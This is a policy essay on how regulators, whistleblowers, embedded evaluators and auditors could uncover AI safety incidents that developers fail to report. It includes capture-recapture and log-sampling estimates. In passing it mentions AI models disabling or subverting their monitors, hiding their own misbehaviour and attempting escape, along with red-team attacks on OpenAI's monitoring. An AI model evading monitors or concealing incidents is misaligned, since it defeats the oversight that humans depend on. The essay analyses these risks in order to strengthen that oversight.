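Employees can know about events that leave no trace outside the company. If legal protection doubled each person's chance of telling an outsider from 2% to 4%, the chance that a secret known to fifty people would get out would rise from 64% to 87%. If only seven people knew, it would rise from 13% to 25%.

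LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two protections for employees in California. Any employee may report a violation of the law to the authorities, including a developer's failure to file a required incident report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the violation happened. The narrower protection, described in the first section, lets safety staff report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk even when the company has broken no law.

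Large developers must also give employees an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. They must send monthly updates to any employee who raises a concern and tell the board about these concerns every quarter.

An engineer may not know whether the company has filed a report, because the reports are confidential. LawAI notes that for urgent incidents this gives the company a reason to tell its staff when it has filed, so that they don't go to the Attorney General needlessly. Lawmakers could require companies to tell their staff about every filing, which would take one email per incident. An engineer who never received the email would then have good grounds for a complaint.

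However, the law doesn't cover contractors, whom developers often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI thinks a court might count contractors as employees if they work full-time for one company for a long period. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, and the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, because the employee can win damages and the law shifts the burden of proof to the company.

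California's whistleblower protections depend on the same narrow definitions as its reporting duty. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to tell the state about the wiki would have struggled to name a violation, since state law probably didn't require a report. The engineer also couldn't plausibly have claimed that the posts threatened 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. LawAI contrasts this with New York, where existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

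OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), issued in January, is broader. It covers contractors as well as employees and lets them take good-faith concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first. But it lists leaks of confidential information to the media as misconduct, so the employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki may have risked their jobs. Under the written policy, it would have been safer to call the Attorney General.

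In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch object that the law leaves the most important disclosures to individuals who may lose their livelihoods. Developers have to report little about a specific danger until it causes harm, so an insider has to decide whether to warn anyone. They also cite a survey in which every respondent, all frontier lab employees, had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and the survey came from an organisation that Koch founded to support whistleblowers, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, an employee who expects officials to do nothing has little reason to risk their job by reporting a danger.

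The wiki case suggests that the percentages above are optimistic. Some OpenAI employees said they had known about the incident for weeks, but two outsiders exposed it using a search engine. People who work together don't decide independently whether to speak. If executives press a team of fifty to keep quiet, the chance that anyone speaks may be closer to that of five people deciding independently than of fifty.

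### Evaluators inside the company

A newer approach is to put outside experts in the developer's offices. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

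OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | Staff and duration | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in set categories |
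| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developer | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some information from staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only in-house |

METR will also work at OpenAI, searching the company's largest training run of one kind for misbehaviour that existing monitors may have missed. The fourth group, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential details or delay publication.

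Apollo's project comes closest to a search for missing incident reports. One of the claims it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. If Apollo found that a model had disabled a monitor, it could use the date to check whether OpenAI had disclosed the incident.

But Apollo might have trouble publishing what it found. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

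An employee with bad news might not talk to Apollo at all, because a confidential tip is nearly impossible. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx also complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff would presumably discuss a strange gap in the logs. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

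Transluce's terms have a different gap, because they wouldn't have let it publish anything about our invented company's unreleased model. The complete findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Executives would therefore have more trouble hiding the matter from the board, but the public and the state might still not hear of it.

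Outside evaluators have weak legal protection if they want to take a concern to a regulator. Ganz and Koch point out that lawmakers cut evaluators' protections from SB 53 at the last minute, so a nondisclosure agreement can forbid such reports. Restoring those protections for reports to officials would be a small change that would make evaluators far more useful for finding unreported incidents.

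### Can evaluators be independent of their hosts?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, although a bank can't tell its examiners to leave.

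The financial ties are weaker than the social ones. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week study of the company's research that ended in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges's point about revocable access seems to me the strongest of the three, because even a scrupulous evaluator will hesitate to publish something that could end that access.

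METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

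Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can judge an evaluator only if they can see the evidence and methods behind its conclusions. Otherwise, a company could choose a friendly evaluator without anyone being able to tell. An incident report should need fewer redactions than a study of how Anthropic does research, since the date and a description of what the model did would rarely help a competitor.

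### Auditors and who pays them

Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, and two new California laws prepare for something similar. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state's November recommendations would make outside verification mandatory during training, development and deployment.

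The main danger is that an auditor will avoid upsetting a client it wants to keep. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If exposing a hidden incident makes losing the client 30 percentage points more likely, it reduces the auditor's expected fees by about $3 million.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a randomised trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid those auditors from a common pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

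The trial is unusually good evidence because factories were chosen at random for the new system. The fall in pollution suggests that managers responded once they expected the regulator to see accurate figures. But the trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

If AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, they will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A state could instead collect a fee from each large developer, pick an auditor at random from its register, and use the fee to pay the auditor. California's register might make this fairly easy to administer, though there may be too few qualified firms at first for random selection to make much difference.

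An auditor's work will be harder to check in AI than in pollution control. A second inspector can measure the emissions from the same chimney, but an auditor of an AI developer's logs would fail mainly by overlooking reportable events. To catch this, two auditors could read the same sample of logs without seeing each other's results. If one found nine reportable events and the other found two, officials would know to question the one who found two.

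Several ways of discovering an incident can together pose a serious threat, even if each is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a hidden incident has a 2% chance of being discovered by outsiders, a 10% chance of being revealed by an employee, a 15% chance of being found by an evaluator and a 20% chance of being found by an auditor. If these chances are independent, the total chance of discovery is 40%. The sanction needed for the $3 million incident is then $4.5 million, compared with $27 million when the chance of discovery is 10%. A manager who keeps the incident among three people and writes nothing down would reduce most of these chances at once, so the true total would probably be lower than 40%.

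### Estimating how many reports are missing

Officials can estimate the number of unreported events by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year, and an evaluator working separately finds 30. Twelve incidents appear on both lists. The evaluator therefore found 12 of the developer's 40, or 30%. If the evaluator also found 30% of all the incidents that happened, its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

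40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 appear on neither. The developer reported 40 of about 100 incidents, so about 60% went unreported. That figure includes honest oversights, so it doesn't measure concealment.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. This will often be wrong. Both the developer and the evaluator are more likely to notice a dramatic incident than a subtle one, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the overlap were 24 instead of 12, the estimate would be only 50. If the evaluator studies models in training while the developer mostly reports problems with released ones, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

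Poor descriptions can distort the estimate too. If officials miss three of the 12 matches because the developer wrote about a "logging fault" and the evaluator about a "disabled monitor", the estimate rises to 133. A shared form with the date and model version would help officials match reports.

A company can also defeat the method by keeping the same incidents off both lists, for example by hiding everything that happens in one secret project from both the state and the evaluator. The method also needs a reasonable number of events, so it suits minor episodes and near misses much better than critical safety incidents. If a developer has only two critical safety incidents a year, the lists will often have no overlap, and the formula then can't produce an estimate.

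### Sampling logs and comparing developers

An auditor can estimate underreporting more directly by reading a random sample of the developer's logs. Suppose a company ran its agents 200,000 times in a quarter, and the auditor reads 500 of those runs and finds five reportable events. That rate of 1% suggests about 2,000 events in all, though with only five events in the sample, the true number could easily be from about 650 to 4,600. If the company reported only 100, even the low end of that range would indicate serious underreporting.

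A random sample will probably miss the rarest events. If one disastrous run is hidden among the 200,000, a sample of 500 has a 0.25% chance of including it. Auditors should therefore also look at runs with warning signs, such as a gap in the log, a monitor that stopped, or an unexpected connection to the internet. They should choose runs from a list that the developer didn't prepare. Records of computing time could help, since auditors could ask the developer to explain a run that used processors for six hours but left no log.

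The logs may also be wrong. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour and argued that developers should protect monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems, according to METR's *Updates*. Later that month, it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

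Comparing similar developers is easier but gives weaker evidence. Suppose one company reports 30 escape attempts per 10,000 runs and a competitor reports three. The competitor may have safer models or worse monitoring, or it may not report all the attempts it detects. If an evaluator then runs the same test on both companies' models and finds nearly equal rates, safer models probably don't explain the gap. That would justify inspecting the competitor, but not fining it.

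Officials could misread the comparison by treating a high count as a sign of danger. A company that monitors its models closely will file more reports than one that hardly looks, so they would be punishing the more careful company.

### The cost of watching

Outside scrutiny is affordable for a large developer. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which would cost roughly $275,000 at the $2,000 per person per day used earlier. At the same rate, six people for four months, as in Apollo's project, would cost about $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest large frontier developer and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

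The security risk may be a bigger worry. Every evaluator with access to a company's systems is another target for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. This is a good reason for evaluators to work on the developer's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic.

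Monitoring can also lead a company to keep fewer records. The company can reduce what auditors find in its logs by deleting them after a week, and staff may discuss awkward matters by phone if evaluators read Slack. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR acknowledged a related danger in June 2025, that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

Rules on record-keeping can limit this. Lawmakers could set a minimum period for keeping logs, and auditors could count a missing log as a finding in itself. OpenAI's policy already treats the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, which gives it a basis for disciplining a manager who moves a conversation somewhere private. But nobody can require employees to write down everything they notice, so some of the most useful evidence will depend on whether they expect to get in trouble for writing it down.
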